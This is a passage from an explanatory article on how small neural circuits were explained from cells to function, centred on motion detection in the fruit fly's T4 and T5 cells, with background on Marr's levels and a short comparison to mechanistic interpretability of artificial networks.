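# When circuit analysis explained function: motion detection, sound localization and other successes in small-circuit neuroscience

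## What does it mean to understand a neural circuit from the bottom up?

A neural circuit is a group of nerve cells whose connections let them do a job together, such as detecting which way an image is moving. For many circuits, neuroscientists know which cells take part and when those cells are active. For far fewer, they can also explain how the circuit works, including what signals come in, what each cell does to them, and why the result is useful to the animal. Six of these cases are motion detection in the fly visual system, motion detection in the mammalian retina, sound localization in barn owls, the fly's internal compass, the path from sense organ to motor output in animals such as the weakly electric fish, and single neurons that multiply one signal by another.

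These successes matter beyond the animals studied. Neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone can work out what a nervous system does by studying its cells and connections, and people who study artificial neural networks have inherited the disagreement. To follow it, a reader needs some vocabulary for neurons, some idea of how researchers observe them, and a clear notion of what counts as an explanation.

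### Neurons and their signals

A neuron's membrane potential is the voltage difference between the inside and outside of the cell. It is typically near −65 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) at rest, and it changes when channels in the membrane open and let charged atoms through. If the potential rises past a threshold, most neurons fire a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond that travels along the cell's output fibre, the axon. Many cells in the retina and in the fly's visual system don't spike, and instead pass on smooth, graded changes of voltage.

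Neurons connect at synapses, where one cell releases a chemical transmitter that opens channels in the next. Excitation moves the receiving cell's potential up towards the threshold for firing, and inhibition moves it down or holds it in place. The strength of a synapse is the size of the change that one incoming signal produces in the receiving cell. The closest equivalent in an artificial network is a weight, the number that multiplies one unit's output before it reaches another.

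Inhibition can work in two ways, and the difference matters for what a circuit is able to compute. Some inhibitory channels pull the potential below its resting value, which acts roughly like subtraction. Others barely move the potential and simply make the membrane leakier, so that excitation has less effect. Take the resting potential as zero, let *E* be the voltage towards which excitation drives the cell, and write *g* for a conductance, the ease with which current passes through a set of open channels. The steady potential is then

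V = g_exc · E / (g_exc + g_inh + g_leak)

The inhibitory term appears only in the denominator, so this kind of inhibition, shunting inhibition, acts roughly like division.

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the sensory world that affects its activity. For a cell in the visual system, this is a patch of the visual scene, usually together with the pattern that has to appear there. The idea dates from the late 1930s and 1940s, when better amplifiers allowed physiologists to record from one neuron at a time. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr recalled the excitement that followed. His clearest example was Horace Barlow's 1953 study of the frog's retina. Barlow found a type of output cell that responded best to something like a small black disc, about a degree across, jerking to and fro within its receptive field.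 When he showed the same disc to an intact frog, it often turned, jumped and snapped at the disc. Barlow named the cells "bug detectors", and it seemed that much of the machinery for catching flies might be in the eye itself.

### The tools

Electrical recording is the oldest of the main methods. An electrode beside a neuron detects its spikes, while one inside the cell or sealed onto its membrane measures the membrane potential, including changes from excitation and inhibition that don't lead to a spike. Electrical recording gives the most direct evidence of what a cell is doing, but usually from only one or a few cells at a time.

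Calcium imaging gives up some of that precision to record many cells at once. Calcium flows into a neuron when the neuron becomes active, so researchers engineer animals whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then film the cells through a microscope. The glow lags behind the voltage and smooths out its fast changes, which is a handicap in circuits where a few thousandths of a second affect the output.

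Researchers silence a cell to find out what it contributes. Genetic methods, especially in the fruit fly, can target a single cell type, a class of neurons with similar shape, connections, gene expression and responses. These methods can make the cells produce a protein that blocks their transmitter release or keeps their membrane potential low. Light-sensitive channels let researchers silence the cells reversibly or activate them.

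To map a circuit's wiring, researchers cut a piece of tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and trace every cell through the stack to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The connectome lists the contacts between each pair of cells, and researchers often use the number of contacts as a rough estimate of the connection's strength. The images do not directly show how strongly each contact affects the receiving cell, and researchers generally have to use other methods to find out whether it excites or inhibits that cell.

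### Marr's three levels

Twenty years after the discovery of bug detectors, Marr had come to think that such findings left something out. Physiologists had reported cells in monkey cortex that responded to hands. Marr accepted the finding but objected that nobody could say how to build such a cell from the outputs of earlier ones, or use the discovery to program a computer to find a hand in a picture. He made a similar criticism of his own 1969 theory of the cerebellum, which proposed that each of its 15 million Purkinje cells (its large output neurons) could learn more than 200 patterns. Even if the theory was right, he wrote, it didn't help anyone program a mechanical arm.

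His remedy was to separate three questions, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

A cash register adds prices because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether the shopper pays for them in two piles. Together, these conditions define addition and rule out multiplication. Marr called this kind of explanation, which covers what a device does and why, a computational theory. A plainer name for this level is "the problem".

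Explaining how a system adds numbers requires both a way of representing the numbers and an algorithm, the sequence of operations that turns the input into the output. With Arabic numerals, the usual algorithm adds the right-hand digits first and carries when the sum exceeds nine. Binary or Roman numerals would need different steps for the same sum.

The implementation is what carries out those steps, such as the gears in an old cash register or the transistors in a newer one. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the machine. Marr also mentions a device made of wooden construction toys that played a faultless game of tic-tac-toe.

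The three levels constrain each other only loosely, which makes things difficult for neuroscience. A correct statement of the problem is compatible with many algorithms. Marr had learnt this from his work with the physicist Tomaso Poggio on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from small differences between the two eyes' images. They proposed one algorithm in 1976 and another in 1979. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain uses something like the second rather than the first, but their theory of the problem did not change.

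The scheme of levels grew out of work on flies. According to Poggio's *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), it began with a 1976 paper on the fly's visual system, in which he and Werner Reichardt distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with the computational problem. Marr and Poggio's joint manifesto, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels because it separated a mechanism from the hardware that realizes it; the standard version has three. Poggio and Reichardt had also held that work at the higher levels shows experimenters which questions to ask lower down, and that one has to study all the levels at once. Poggio came to regret that this view was lost when Marr's book emphasized how independent the levels are.

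### Starting from the parts or from the problem

Marr's levels give definite meanings to "bottom-up" and "top-down", which people often use loosely. Bottom-up research starts from the implementation, meaning cells and their connections, and works towards an account of what the system does. Top-down research starts from the problem or the behaviour, looks for an algorithm, and only then looks for the cells. The terms describe where a project begins, and most projects go on to work in both directions. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that this helps because a clear statement of the problem narrows the search for algorithms, and knowledge of the hardware rules out algorithms that it could not run.

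Marr thought we should start from the top. In his best-known comparison, a person who studies only feathers will never understand bird flight, because the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) made the case again at a time when tools were much better. Biologists have the genome, cell types and complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, yet in 2017 these critics found the link from all this to the worm's behaviour frustratingly incomplete. They recommend that, in most cases, researchers analyse behaviour carefully before studying neurons. Krakauer still defended this view when he discussed the paper on Rutt's podcast, in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*.

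The most vivid evidence on this side comes from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. The chip's workings are documented, and enthusiasts had already reconstructed all of its wiring from microscope images, accurately enough to simulate it running video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

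They damaged the 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damage to any one of another 186 stopped only one. It would be wrong to call any of these *Donkey Kong* transistors, because transistors take part in simple operations, such as adding, that have nothing to do with any particular game. They also measured how transistor activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors appeared strongly tuned to it, but none of the five they displayed was directly related to pixel brightness. An automatic analysis of the wiring was more successful, identifying the transistors that store the chip's state and those that control its registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation. Still, none of the methods revealed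 the basic cycle in which a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

The study is a strong warning about a certain way of working, but it is weaker evidence against bottom-up explanation, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge some of the reasons. Starting up a game uses much of the chip at once, and they say the damage experiments would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions were running. They could also have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Krakauer and colleagues cite the study with approval but object that ten seconds of a game with nobody playing hardly counts as behaviour. The chip also has only one physical kind of transistor. Jonas and Kording count this among the things that should make it easier to understand than a brain, but it also removes a clue. In an animal, differences between cell types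 are often the first hint that two cells do different work, and they allow an experimenter to silence one type and spare its neighbours.

The chip shows that complete data and routine analysis are not enough, but it leaves open whether studying cells and connections can reveal function under better conditions. People therefore cite the small animal circuits as precedents, because if low-level evidence has ever helped to produce a correct account of what a nervous system computes, these are among the most likely places to find it. But Krakauer and colleagues claim the barn owl and the electric fish as successes for theory and behaviour, and whether the theory or the circuit came first varies from case to case.

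The question also matters in practice to researchers who study artificial neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into algorithms that people can follow. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe it as a bottom-up approach and contrast it with top-down methods that search a network's activity for high-level concepts. Like Jonas and Kording with their chip, researchers who have a model's weights can read every connection, record every unit and delete any part. But a single unit may respond to both cats and cars and so have no simple label, an obstacle that the chip did not pose in this form. Marr would have recognised the complaint by He and colleagues that work in the field had concentrated on the implementation and left the computational level comparatively unexplored.

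### Four tests

One can hold any claim to have explained a circuit to four tests.

1. Someone has written the algorithm down, explicitly enough that another person could run it on a computer.
2. Researchers have matched the algorithm's parts to identified cells, so that each operation happens in a known cell type or at a known synapse.
3. Interfering with a part has the effect that the account predicts.
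4. The account explains something the animal does.

Writing down a circuit's algorithm requires saying more than that the circuit "underlies", "mediates" or "is involved in" a behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues list these among the verbs that papers commonly use to link the two, and point out that such sentences only repeat the finding that the circuit and the behaviour are associated. Marr set a similar standard when he argued that those who really knew how vision finds an edge should be able to program it.

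An algorithm can describe and predict an animal's behaviour without identifying the neurons that carry it out. One example is Reichardt and Poggio's account of how a housefly pursues a small target, which Marr regarded as a model of understanding. The visual signal that steers the fly left or right is the sum of two terms, D(ψ) + r·ψ̇, where ψ is the target's angle in the fly's visual field and ψ̇ is the speed at which that angle changes. The first term keeps the target centred, and in the second r is roughly constant. The values suit the pursuit of another fly a few inches away, and Marr noted that a fly chasing a distant elephant would fail to intercept it. The equation predicts the fly's behaviour and gives information about the minimum complexity of the underlying network, but it doesn't show which cells are involved.

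A weak form of the interference test is easy to pass. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that those with faulty displays all have damaged video cards. She has shown that the card is necessary, but not how it works. A stronger test is to predict a specific effect in advance, for instance that silencing one cell type will abolish the response to upward motion and leave the response to downward motion intact. A null result is harder to interpret, because other parts of a nervous system can sometimes take over from a damaged one.

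The link to behaviour is the test physiologists are most tempted to take for granted. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's cortex that fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do the same. Many researchers concluded that these cells allow the monkey to understand the other's intentions. Krakauer and colleagues object that none of the experiments included an independent behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything.

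## How does a fly's brain detect the direction of motion?

When an insect's surroundings slide to the right, the insect turns right too. If the whole scene moves at once, the animal has most likely drifted off course, and turning with the scene corrects the drift. Biologists use this behaviour, called the optomotor response, to find out what an insect sees. They surround the animal with moving stripes and measure how strongly it turns.

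A single photoreceptor, or light-sensing cell, can't detect the direction of motion. Its signal follows the brightness of one small patch of the scene, and that brightness changes in the same way whether a bright stripe crosses from the left or the right. Only the order in which neighbouring photoreceptors respond reveals the direction, so some later cell has to compare signals from at least two of them over time.

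### Delay, multiply, subtract

Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt used experiments on a beetle, published in 1956, to work out how the comparison might be made. They tethered a weevil of the genus *Chlorophanus* so that it walked in place on a ball, and studied how it turned in response to moving patterns. *How Flies See Motion* (Borst and Groschner, 2023) traces the basic idea to Exner, who suggested in 1894 that signals from neighbouring points of the eye spread through the nervous system and meet in different places depending on which set out first. Hassenstein and Reichardt turned this idea into a precise list of operations that made no reference to nerve cells.

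The detector compares signals from two neighbouring points in the visual field, A on the left and B on the right. It delays A's signal and then multiplies it by B's. A stripe moving rightwards reaches A first. If the delay roughly matches the time the stripe takes to travel from A to B, the two signals arrive together and their product is large. A stripe moving leftwards reaches B first, so B's signal has largely passed by the time A's delayed signal arrives, and the product is small. Adding the signals would not work, because the sum, totalled over time, is the same for both directions. The operation has to be nonlinear, meaning that the effect of two signals together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

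The detector also contains a mirror-image copy of this arrangement, which delays B's signal and multiplies it by A's. The detector subtracts the copy's output from the original's. The result is positive for rightward motion and equally large but negative for leftward motion.

Because every step is explicit, anyone can calculate what the detector will do. Suppose the pattern is a grating whose brightness varies as a sine wave, repeating every λ degrees of visual angle, with contrast *C*. If it drifts at *v* degrees per second, each point goes through *v*/λ cycles per second. Write ω for 2π times that frequency and Δφ for the angle between A and B. Leaving out the average brightness, which contributes equally to both halves of the detector and cancels, the two signals are

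A(t) = C sin(ωt) and B(t) = C sin(ωt − θ), where θ = 2πΔφ/λ

The simplest way to delay a signal is a low-pass filter, which smooths out fast changes and makes slow ones lag. A filter with time constant τ divides the height of each sine wave by √(1 + ω²τ²) and makes it lag by an angle α, where tan α = ωτ. The average product of two sine waves of the same frequency is half the product of their heights, times the cosine of the angle between them. The two halves of the detector therefore have the average outputs

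½C² cos(θ − α) / √(1 + ω²τ²) and ½C² cos(θ + α) / √(1 + ω²τ²)

The difference between the two cosines is 2 sin θ sin α, and sin α equals ωτ/√(1 + ω²τ²). Subtracting one half from the other leaves the mean response:

R = C² · sin(2πΔφ/λ) · ωτ / (1 + ω²τ²)

The first factor makes the response proportional to the square of the contrast, so halving the contrast cuts the response to a quarter. The second depends on how far apart the pattern's repeats are relative to the spacing of the points the eye samples. In a fruit fly, these points are roughly 5° apart, so a pattern that repeats every 20° gives a value of 1 and one that repeats every 40° gives 0.71. A pattern that repeats every 8° gives a negative value, so the detector signals motion in the wrong direction.

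The last factor determines the effect of speed. It is zero when the pattern stands still, peaks at ½ when ωτ = 1, and falls again at higher frequencies. With a time constant of 50 milliseconds, the peak is at ω = 20 radians per second, or about 3.2 cycles per second. This corresponds to 64° per second for the pattern that repeats every 20° and 127° per second for the one that repeats every 40°. The 20° pattern produces the same response at 32° per second as at 127°, four fifths of the maximum. The detector's output therefore doesn't identify the speed, and it also varies with contrast and stripe width. It does reliably give the direction of motion for patterns that are coarse enough.

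The speed to which the model responds most strongly depends on the pattern. This makes the model easy to test, because an animal that measured speed directly would respond most strongly to the same speed for every pattern. Experimenters varied the frequency and contrast of moving patterns and even showed flies optical illusions. According to Borst and Groschner, the flies' turning, and the activity of large neurons that help them steer, agreed closely with the model's predictions. Researchers came to believe that the fly's neurons must carry out the delay, multiplication and subtraction, although the behaviour could not show which neurons performed each step.

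### A veto instead of a product

Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different algorithm in 1965, after recording from the rabbit's retina. They considered two ways a cell could come to prefer one direction. In one, the delayed signal from A helps B's signal through, which is close to Hassenstein and Reichardt's multiplication. In the other, a delayed signal blocks B's signal.

Barlow and Levick's detector delays the signal from a point C, to the right of B, instead of the signal from A. A stripe moving left reaches C first, and C's delayed signal arrives at the detector just as the stripe crosses B, cancelling B's response. A stripe moving right crosses B first, so C's signal arrives too late to veto the response. The detector thus gets its selectivity by suppressing the response to the wrong (null) direction, whereas Hassenstein and Reichardt's multiplication enhances the response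 to the preferred direction. Dividing B's signal by C's delayed signal approximates the veto.

The fly combines the two. In 2016, two groups, Haag and colleagues and Leong and colleagues, recorded from the fly's motion-sensitive neurons and found that a detector with three arms described their responses best:

output = (delayed A × B) ÷ delayed C

For a detector that prefers rightward motion, A is the left point, B the centre and C the right. Researchers then had to find three sets of cells that supply these signals, and a mechanism in the receiving neuron that can multiply and divide.

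### From the eye to the T4 and T5 cells

Most of this work uses the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Each of its eyes has about 750 facets, each aimed about 5° away from its neighbours, which gives the fly poor resolution but a nearly complete view of its surroundings. The optic lobes, directly beneath the eyes, make up at least half of the brain. Signals pass through four regions of the optic lobe, the lamina, medulla, lobula and lobula plate. Each region repeats the layout of the eye in a grid of columns, so cells in neighbouring columns handle neighbouring points of the scene. Each column contains roughly 100 cell types, arranged so regularly that an anatomist can tell which point in the scene an input comes from by finding its column.

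Photoreceptors contact a handful of cell types in the lamina, L1 to L5, and from there the pathway splits into one stream that carries information about brightening (the ON pathway) and another about darkening (the OFF pathway). Joesch and colleagues showed this in 2010 by blocking the output of one lamina cell type at a time. The fly's large motion-sensitive neurons responded less to moving bright edges when L1 was blocked, and less to moving dark edges when L2 was blocked. Later work showed that L3 and L4 are also part of the OFF pathway. The mammalian retina also has separate ON and OFF pathways.

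The ON pathway leads to motion detectors called T4 cells, and the OFF pathway leads to T5 cells. The neuroanatomists Cajal and Sánchez drew both types in 1915, but the cells are so small that for decades physiologists failed to record from them. In 2013 Maisak and colleagues instead used calcium imaging, limiting the fluorescent protein to T4 and T5 cells. Each type has four subtypes, and each subtype sends its axons to one of four layers in the lobula plate. When the researchers moved gratings forwards, backwards, up and down in front of the fly, a different layer lit up for each direction. T4 cells responded to bright edges and T5 cells mainly to dark ones.

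When both T4 and T5 cells are blocked, the large neurons downstream lose all responses to motion, and tethered flies stop turning with a moving scene. The flies also no longer adjust their walking speed to the flow of the scene, and they fail to land on or avoid looming objects. In free flight, their paths become about as crooked as those of normal flies in complete darkness. A fly with one wing clipped can usually compensate for the uneven thrust, but without T4 and T5 it flies in circles. Blocking only T4 makes the downstream neurons and the turning response insensitive to bright moving edges but not dark ones, and blocking only T5 does the reverse. These results pass the stronger kind of interference test because researchers could predict from each cell type's responses what its loss would abolish and spare.

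### How a T4 cell multiplies

A T4 cell receives its synapses on a branching fibre called a dendrite. The dendrite extends over several columns, and its tips point towards the side that motion in the cell's preferred direction comes from. The connectome shows that different cell types contact the dendrite at its tips, middle and base.

| Place on the dendrite | Input cells | Transmitter and effect on T4 | Response to light |
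|---|---|---|---|
| Tips, which a preferred stimulus reaches first | Mi9 | Glutamate, inhibits | Active in the dark, falls silent in light; slow |
| Middle | Mi1, Tm3 | Acetylcholine, excites | Becomes active; fast |
| Base, which a preferred stimulus reaches last | Mi4, C3 (and CT1) | GABA, inhibits | Becomes active; slow |

All four subtypes of T4 have the same three zones in the same order. They differ only in which way the dendrite points, and that determines the direction each one prefers. Hörmann and colleagues demonstrated this link in 2020 using the gene *grain*, which is normally active only in the subtypes that prefer upward and back-to-front motion. When they switched it on in all T4 cells, all of them took on the dendrite orientations and response properties of those two subtypes. Zhao, Gruntman and colleagues (2025) report in *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila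 motion vision* that shape and function match closely enough to predict a cell's directional tuning from its anatomy.

The three zones look like the three arms of the detector. Mi9 occupies the place of point A, whose signal should enhance the response, but Mi9's transmitter inhibits T4. Mi9 can still enhance the response because it inhibits T4 continuously in the dark and stops when a bright edge arrives. Light at point A therefore removes inhibition from T4, which makes the cell more sensitive to any excitation that comes next.

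The formula for shunting inhibition shows how this can amount to multiplication:

V = g_exc · E / (g_exc + g_inh + g_leak)

Let *E*, the voltage towards which excitation drives the cell, be 60 millivolts, and let the excitatory conductance equal the leak. If Mi9 holds open an inhibitory conductance three times the leak, the excitation raises the voltage by 60 × 1/(1 + 3 + 1) = 12 millivolts. If light has just silenced Mi9, the same excitation raises it by 60 × 1/(1 + 0 + 1) = 30 millivolts. Silencing Mi9 without excitation leaves the voltage unchanged, because the numerator is then zero. The two events therefore raise the voltage by 30 millivolts when they coincide, compared with a total of 12 when they occur separately.

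Two excitatory inputs could not do the same in a passive membrane, which has no channels that open and close with the voltage. In this example, one excitatory input without inhibition produces 30 millivolts, and two together produce 40, less than double.

This mechanism, called multiplicative disinhibition, is only roughly a multiplication, because the effect of removing the inhibition depends on the strength of the excitation. Removing the inhibition makes the response 2.5 times larger in this case, but would make it almost four times larger for a very faint excitation and only twice as large for an excitation twice as strong as this one.

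The timing of its inputs makes the T4 cell selective for direction. An edge moving at 30° per second takes about 160 milliseconds to pass from one column to the next. When it moves in the preferred direction, it reaches Mi9's column first. Mi9 falls silent slowly, so its inhibition is weakest when the edge reaches the middle column and Mi1 and Tm3 rapidly excite the cell. Mi4 and C3 inhibit the cell only after the edge has moved on. An edge moving in the opposite, or null, direction activates Mi4 and C3 first, and their slow inhibition is still strong when the excitation arrives. Mi9 also keeps inhibiting the cell because the edge hasn't yet reached its column.

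Several researchers had proposed versions of this scheme based on simulations. Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, tested it by recording the voltage of T4 cells and their five main input types in living flies while edges moved across a screen. They confirmed that Mi9's voltage falls when its part of the scene brightens. They also puffed glutamate, Mi9's transmitter, onto T4 dendrites. This lowered the cells' voltage by only 3.7 millivolts but cut their input resistance by a quarter. Input resistance is how much the voltage changes for a given injected current, and it falls as a membrane becomes leakier. Shunting inhibition is expected to cause a large drop in resistance with a small change in voltage, as seen here.

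Glutamate acts on T4 through a chloride channel, GluClα. Groschner and colleagues reduced GluClα in T4 cells alone using RNA interference, which destroys the messenger RNA for a chosen protein. Puffs of glutamate then no longer changed the cells' voltage or resistance. In the dark, without added glutamate, the altered cells' resting voltage was about 12 millivolts higher than that of normal cells, and their input resistance was 6.70 gigaohms instead of 5.28. In a normal fly, glutamate must therefore hold these channels open when the scene is dark.

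The theory also predicts that the cell's resistance should rise briefly when Mi9 stops inhibiting it, just before excitation peaks. To test this, the researchers repeatedly showed each fly the same moving edge while injecting a different current into the cell each time. For a bright edge moving in the preferred direction, the resistance rose to about 147% of its starting value before the voltage peaked. For every other combination of edge and direction, the resistance did not rise and if anything fell. Cells without GluClα showed no rise because their resistance was already at that level before the edge arrived.

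Groschner and colleagues then tested whether a passive membrane could explain the cells' behaviour. They built a simulation that converted the measured voltages of the five input types into conductances and calculated the T4 cell's voltage from a longer version of the formula above. It reproduced the responses to bright and dark edges in both directions without any voltage-dependent channels. The fit wasn't perfect, possibly because the model left out two kinds of cell that supply about 15% of the dendrite's inputs. The researchers also had to fit a gain and a threshold for each input type, as well as the size and resting voltage of the leak. But the input voltages, and the voltages towards which each transmitter drives the cell, came from recordings and a model of those recordings, which left much less room for adjustment than in earlier simulations.

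Losing GluClα also made T4 cells less selective for direction. The researchers moved bright edges in 36 directions. An edge moving 60° away from the preferred direction produced 73% of the maximum response in normal T4 cells and 90% in cells without GluClα. Reducing a different glutamate receptor, which T4 cells barely use, left the figure at 73%. Peak voltages showed that GluClα acts mainly by reducing the response to non-preferred directions, especially those in which Mi4 and C3 provide no inhibition.

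Reducing GluClα in T4 and T5 cells also changed the flies' behaviour. They turned too much in response to bright edges but responded normally to dark ones. T4 cells carry the channel on both their dendrites and their axons, but T5 cells carry it only at the ends of their axons, so the fault very probably lies in the T4 dendrites. In another test, walking flies controlled the position of a dark vertical bar by turning. Normal flies kept the bar in front of them, but the altered flies did so no more often than chance would predict. This result is harder to attribute to the dendrites, because a dark bar has both a dark edge and a bright one, and the manipulation affected both cell types.

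Release from inhibition sharpens a T4 cell's direction tuning, and delayed inhibition from Mi4 and C3 also contributes to that tuning. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), a network with the fly's wiring gets its T4 direction selectivity mainly from the timing of Mi4's inhibition. However, *FlyHack* (2026) found that across 50 such models, only 190 of 400 preferred directions in T4 and T5 were within 45° of the real ones.

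### Subtraction

The T4 and T5 cells pass their signals to lobula plate tangential cells, large neurons that each collect input from hundreds of columns. These include the vertical system cells, whose voltage rises when the scene moves down and falls when it moves up, as expected from the subtraction in Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector.

T4 and T5 cause the rise by exciting the tangential cells that share their layer of the lobula plate. The fall requires inhibition from other cells, and two findings suggested that T4 and T5 drive those cells. Blocking T4 and T5 abolished the fall as well as the rise, and activating them with light produced a fast excitation in the tangential cells followed by a slower inhibition.

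In 2015 Mauss and colleagues identified the intermediate cells and named them lobula plate intrinsic (LPi) cells. The layers for opposite directions are adjacent, and each LPi cell connects two of them. One type is excited in layer 3, where the T4 and T5 cells prefer upward motion, and inhibits vertical system cells in layer 4, where the T4 and T5 cells prefer downward motion. When the researchers silenced these LPi cells, upward motion no longer lowered the voltage of the vertical system cells, but their response to downward motion was unchanged.

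The fly's circuit is more efficient than Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector, which calculates motion in both directions at every point and then subtracts one from the other. The fly calculates each direction once and uses the result twice, as excitation in one layer and, through the LPi cells, as inhibition in the next. Its tangential cells do the subtraction on their dendrites while adding up signals from across the scene.

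T4 and T5 already distinguish directions well, which raises the question of why the fly also subtracts. Theorists had thought subtraction was needed because a single multiplication distinguishes directions poorly. Mauss and colleagues found another reason in the patterns a fly sees as it moves. When a fly travels straight ahead, the scene expands, so objects above its path drift upwards and those below drift downwards. A cell excited by downward motion alone would respond to the lower half of this pattern as though the fly were rotating. Normally, inhibition from the upper half cancels that response. After the researchers silenced the LPi cells, vertical system cells responded to expanding patterns, and even to random motion, much as they did to downward motion.

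### Questions that remained open in 2023

Borst and Groschner concluded in 2023 that researchers had found the neural counterparts of delay, multiplication and subtraction, at least in the ON pathway. They also listed several gaps, and work since then has narrowed three of them.

T5 cells also respond more strongly when two inputs arrive in the right order, but they can't use the mechanism that works in T4. The inputs to the tips and middle of a T5 dendrite all excite it and all respond to darkening, so there is no equivalent of Mi9 to release the cell from inhibition. The cell seemed to be multiplying two excitatory signals, which a passive membrane can't do.

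Vieira, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution and voltage dependence of ion channels shape single-neuron computations*, propose that the extra amplification comes from sodium channels in the axon. These channels normally produce spikes by opening as the voltage rises, letting in sodium that raises it further, and then shutting off. T4 and T5 cells make the channel, yet nobody has recorded spikes from them. Vieira and colleagues took the version of the channel that these cells use most and expressed it in cultured fly cells, where they could control the voltage precisely. They found that the voltage ranges over which it opens and shuts off almost coincide. Half of the channels are open at −41 millivolts, and half are unavailable at −43. In other versions of the channel, these values are about 20 millivolts apart. Because the ranges overlap, some channels stay open between about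 −60 and −30 millivolts, producing a small, steady inward current. A second excitatory input that arrives while the first has already raised the voltage opens more of these channels, so it has a larger effect than it would on its own.

When the researchers put this current into a detailed simulation of a T5 cell, the model cell responded selectively to direction without a built-in multiplication. Shifting the channel's shut-off range by 15 millivolts, so that the overlap disappeared, removed the amplification and worsened the tuning. The researchers measured the channel directly, but the evidence for its role in motion vision so far comes from simulation. Vieira and colleagues say that proving this role will require changing the channel in flies.

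It was also unclear what causes the delays. Some of the input cells respond to a change in brightness with a brief pulse and others with a slow, sustained signal, and the detector relies on this difference. Yet cells of nearly identical shape can differ greatly in speed. To find the cause, Borst (2025), in *Differential temporal filtering in the fly optic lobe*, simulated five neighbouring columns with 65 cell types each, wired according to the connectome. He gave every cell the same capacitance and leak, so that no cell was slower than another because of its passive membrane, and adjusted the gains until the simulated responses of 13 cell types matched the recorded ones.

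The best match depended on the H-current in the lamina cells L1 and L2. When light lowers the voltage of these cells, this opens channels that carry the H-current, which pulls the voltage back up, so a steady light produces only a brief response. Without this current, the simulated downstream cells all gave sustained responses, and the difference between fast and slow inputs disappeared.

This supports Borst's view that the differences in speed begin in the lamina, but it doesn't prove it. A separate version of the simulation, which he fitted without an H-current, also matched the data well, with an error of about 7%, by using connections between cells, including feedback loops. But it got the lamina cell L5 wrong, and many of its responses oscillated in a way that suggests instability. Removing the H-current from real flies would decide between the two explanations. Borst predicts that this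 would change the timing of many cells in the medulla and, as a result, the selectivity of T4 and T5.

The last gap was explaining why T4 and T5 each receive seven kinds of input when a three-arm detector needs only three. Earlier experiments had found that Mi1 and Tm3, which excite the same part of the T4 dendrite, serve different ranges of speed. For most of the others, blocking a cell does not cleanly isolate its role, because the input cells also connect to one another and silencing one affects the rest.

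Henning, Ketkar and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila*, show that direction selectivity in T4 and T5 depends partly on processing that happens before signals reach them. They studied C2 and C3, two inhibitory cell types that send signals from the medulla back to the lamina. C3 provides only about 2% of the synapses onto T4, and C2 provides none. Even so, silencing either type made T4 less selective for direction, and silencing both reduced its selectivity further. T5 became less selective when C2 was silenced, and even less so when both were. In each case the main change was a stronger response to motion in the wrong directions. T4 cells also began to respond strongly when the whole screen became brighter, which normally has almost no effect on them. C2 and C3 most likely affect T4 through the cells that feed it. Silencing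 C2 made Mi1, one of these cells, respond to light more strongly and more slowly.

The result also helps explain a puzzle from earlier experiments. Drugs that block GABA receptors throughout the visual system abolish direction selectivity in T4 and T5, but removing the main GABA receptor from T5 cells alone hardly affects it. Both findings make sense if much of the important inhibition acts on cells further upstream.

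Flies without working C2 cells still turned in the direction of a moving edge, but they were slow to stop. A normal fly's turning peaked 300 to 400 milliseconds after the edge began to move and then declined, while a fly without working C2 cells kept turning for as long as the edge moved. When two edges followed each other, each moving for half a second, normal flies made two distinct turns, and the others made what looked like a single long turn. In dim light the difference disappeared because normal flies could no longer separate the two edges either.

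## How does the mammalian retina detect direction, and what did electron microscopy add?

In a mammal's retina, photoreceptors pass their signals to bipolar cells, which excite ganglion cells, the output neurons whose axons form the optic nerve. Horizontal cells and amacrine cells carry signals sideways between these pathways. Some ganglion cells are selective for direction, and Barlow and Levick based their veto algorithm on recordings from these cells in the rabbit. It took decades to find out which cells supply the veto.

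### Recordings from the rabbit

Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The mechanism of directionally selective units in rabbit's retina*, first ruled out simpler explanations for direction selectivity. Blur in the eye could not be the cause, because two cells in the same patch of retina could prefer opposite directions. The cells also did not respond sooner to light on one side of their receptive fields than on the other. Such a difference might have made the signals from a moving spot arrive together when it moved in one direction only.

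They then moved a black-and-white edge behind a slit, and narrowed the slit until a cell's responses to the two directions no longer differed. For ten cells, this happened at slit widths between 0.1° and 0.4° of visual angle, although a whole receptive field could be about 3° across. Each receptive field therefore had to contain many small detectors, perhaps a dozen or more, that compare pairs of nearby points.

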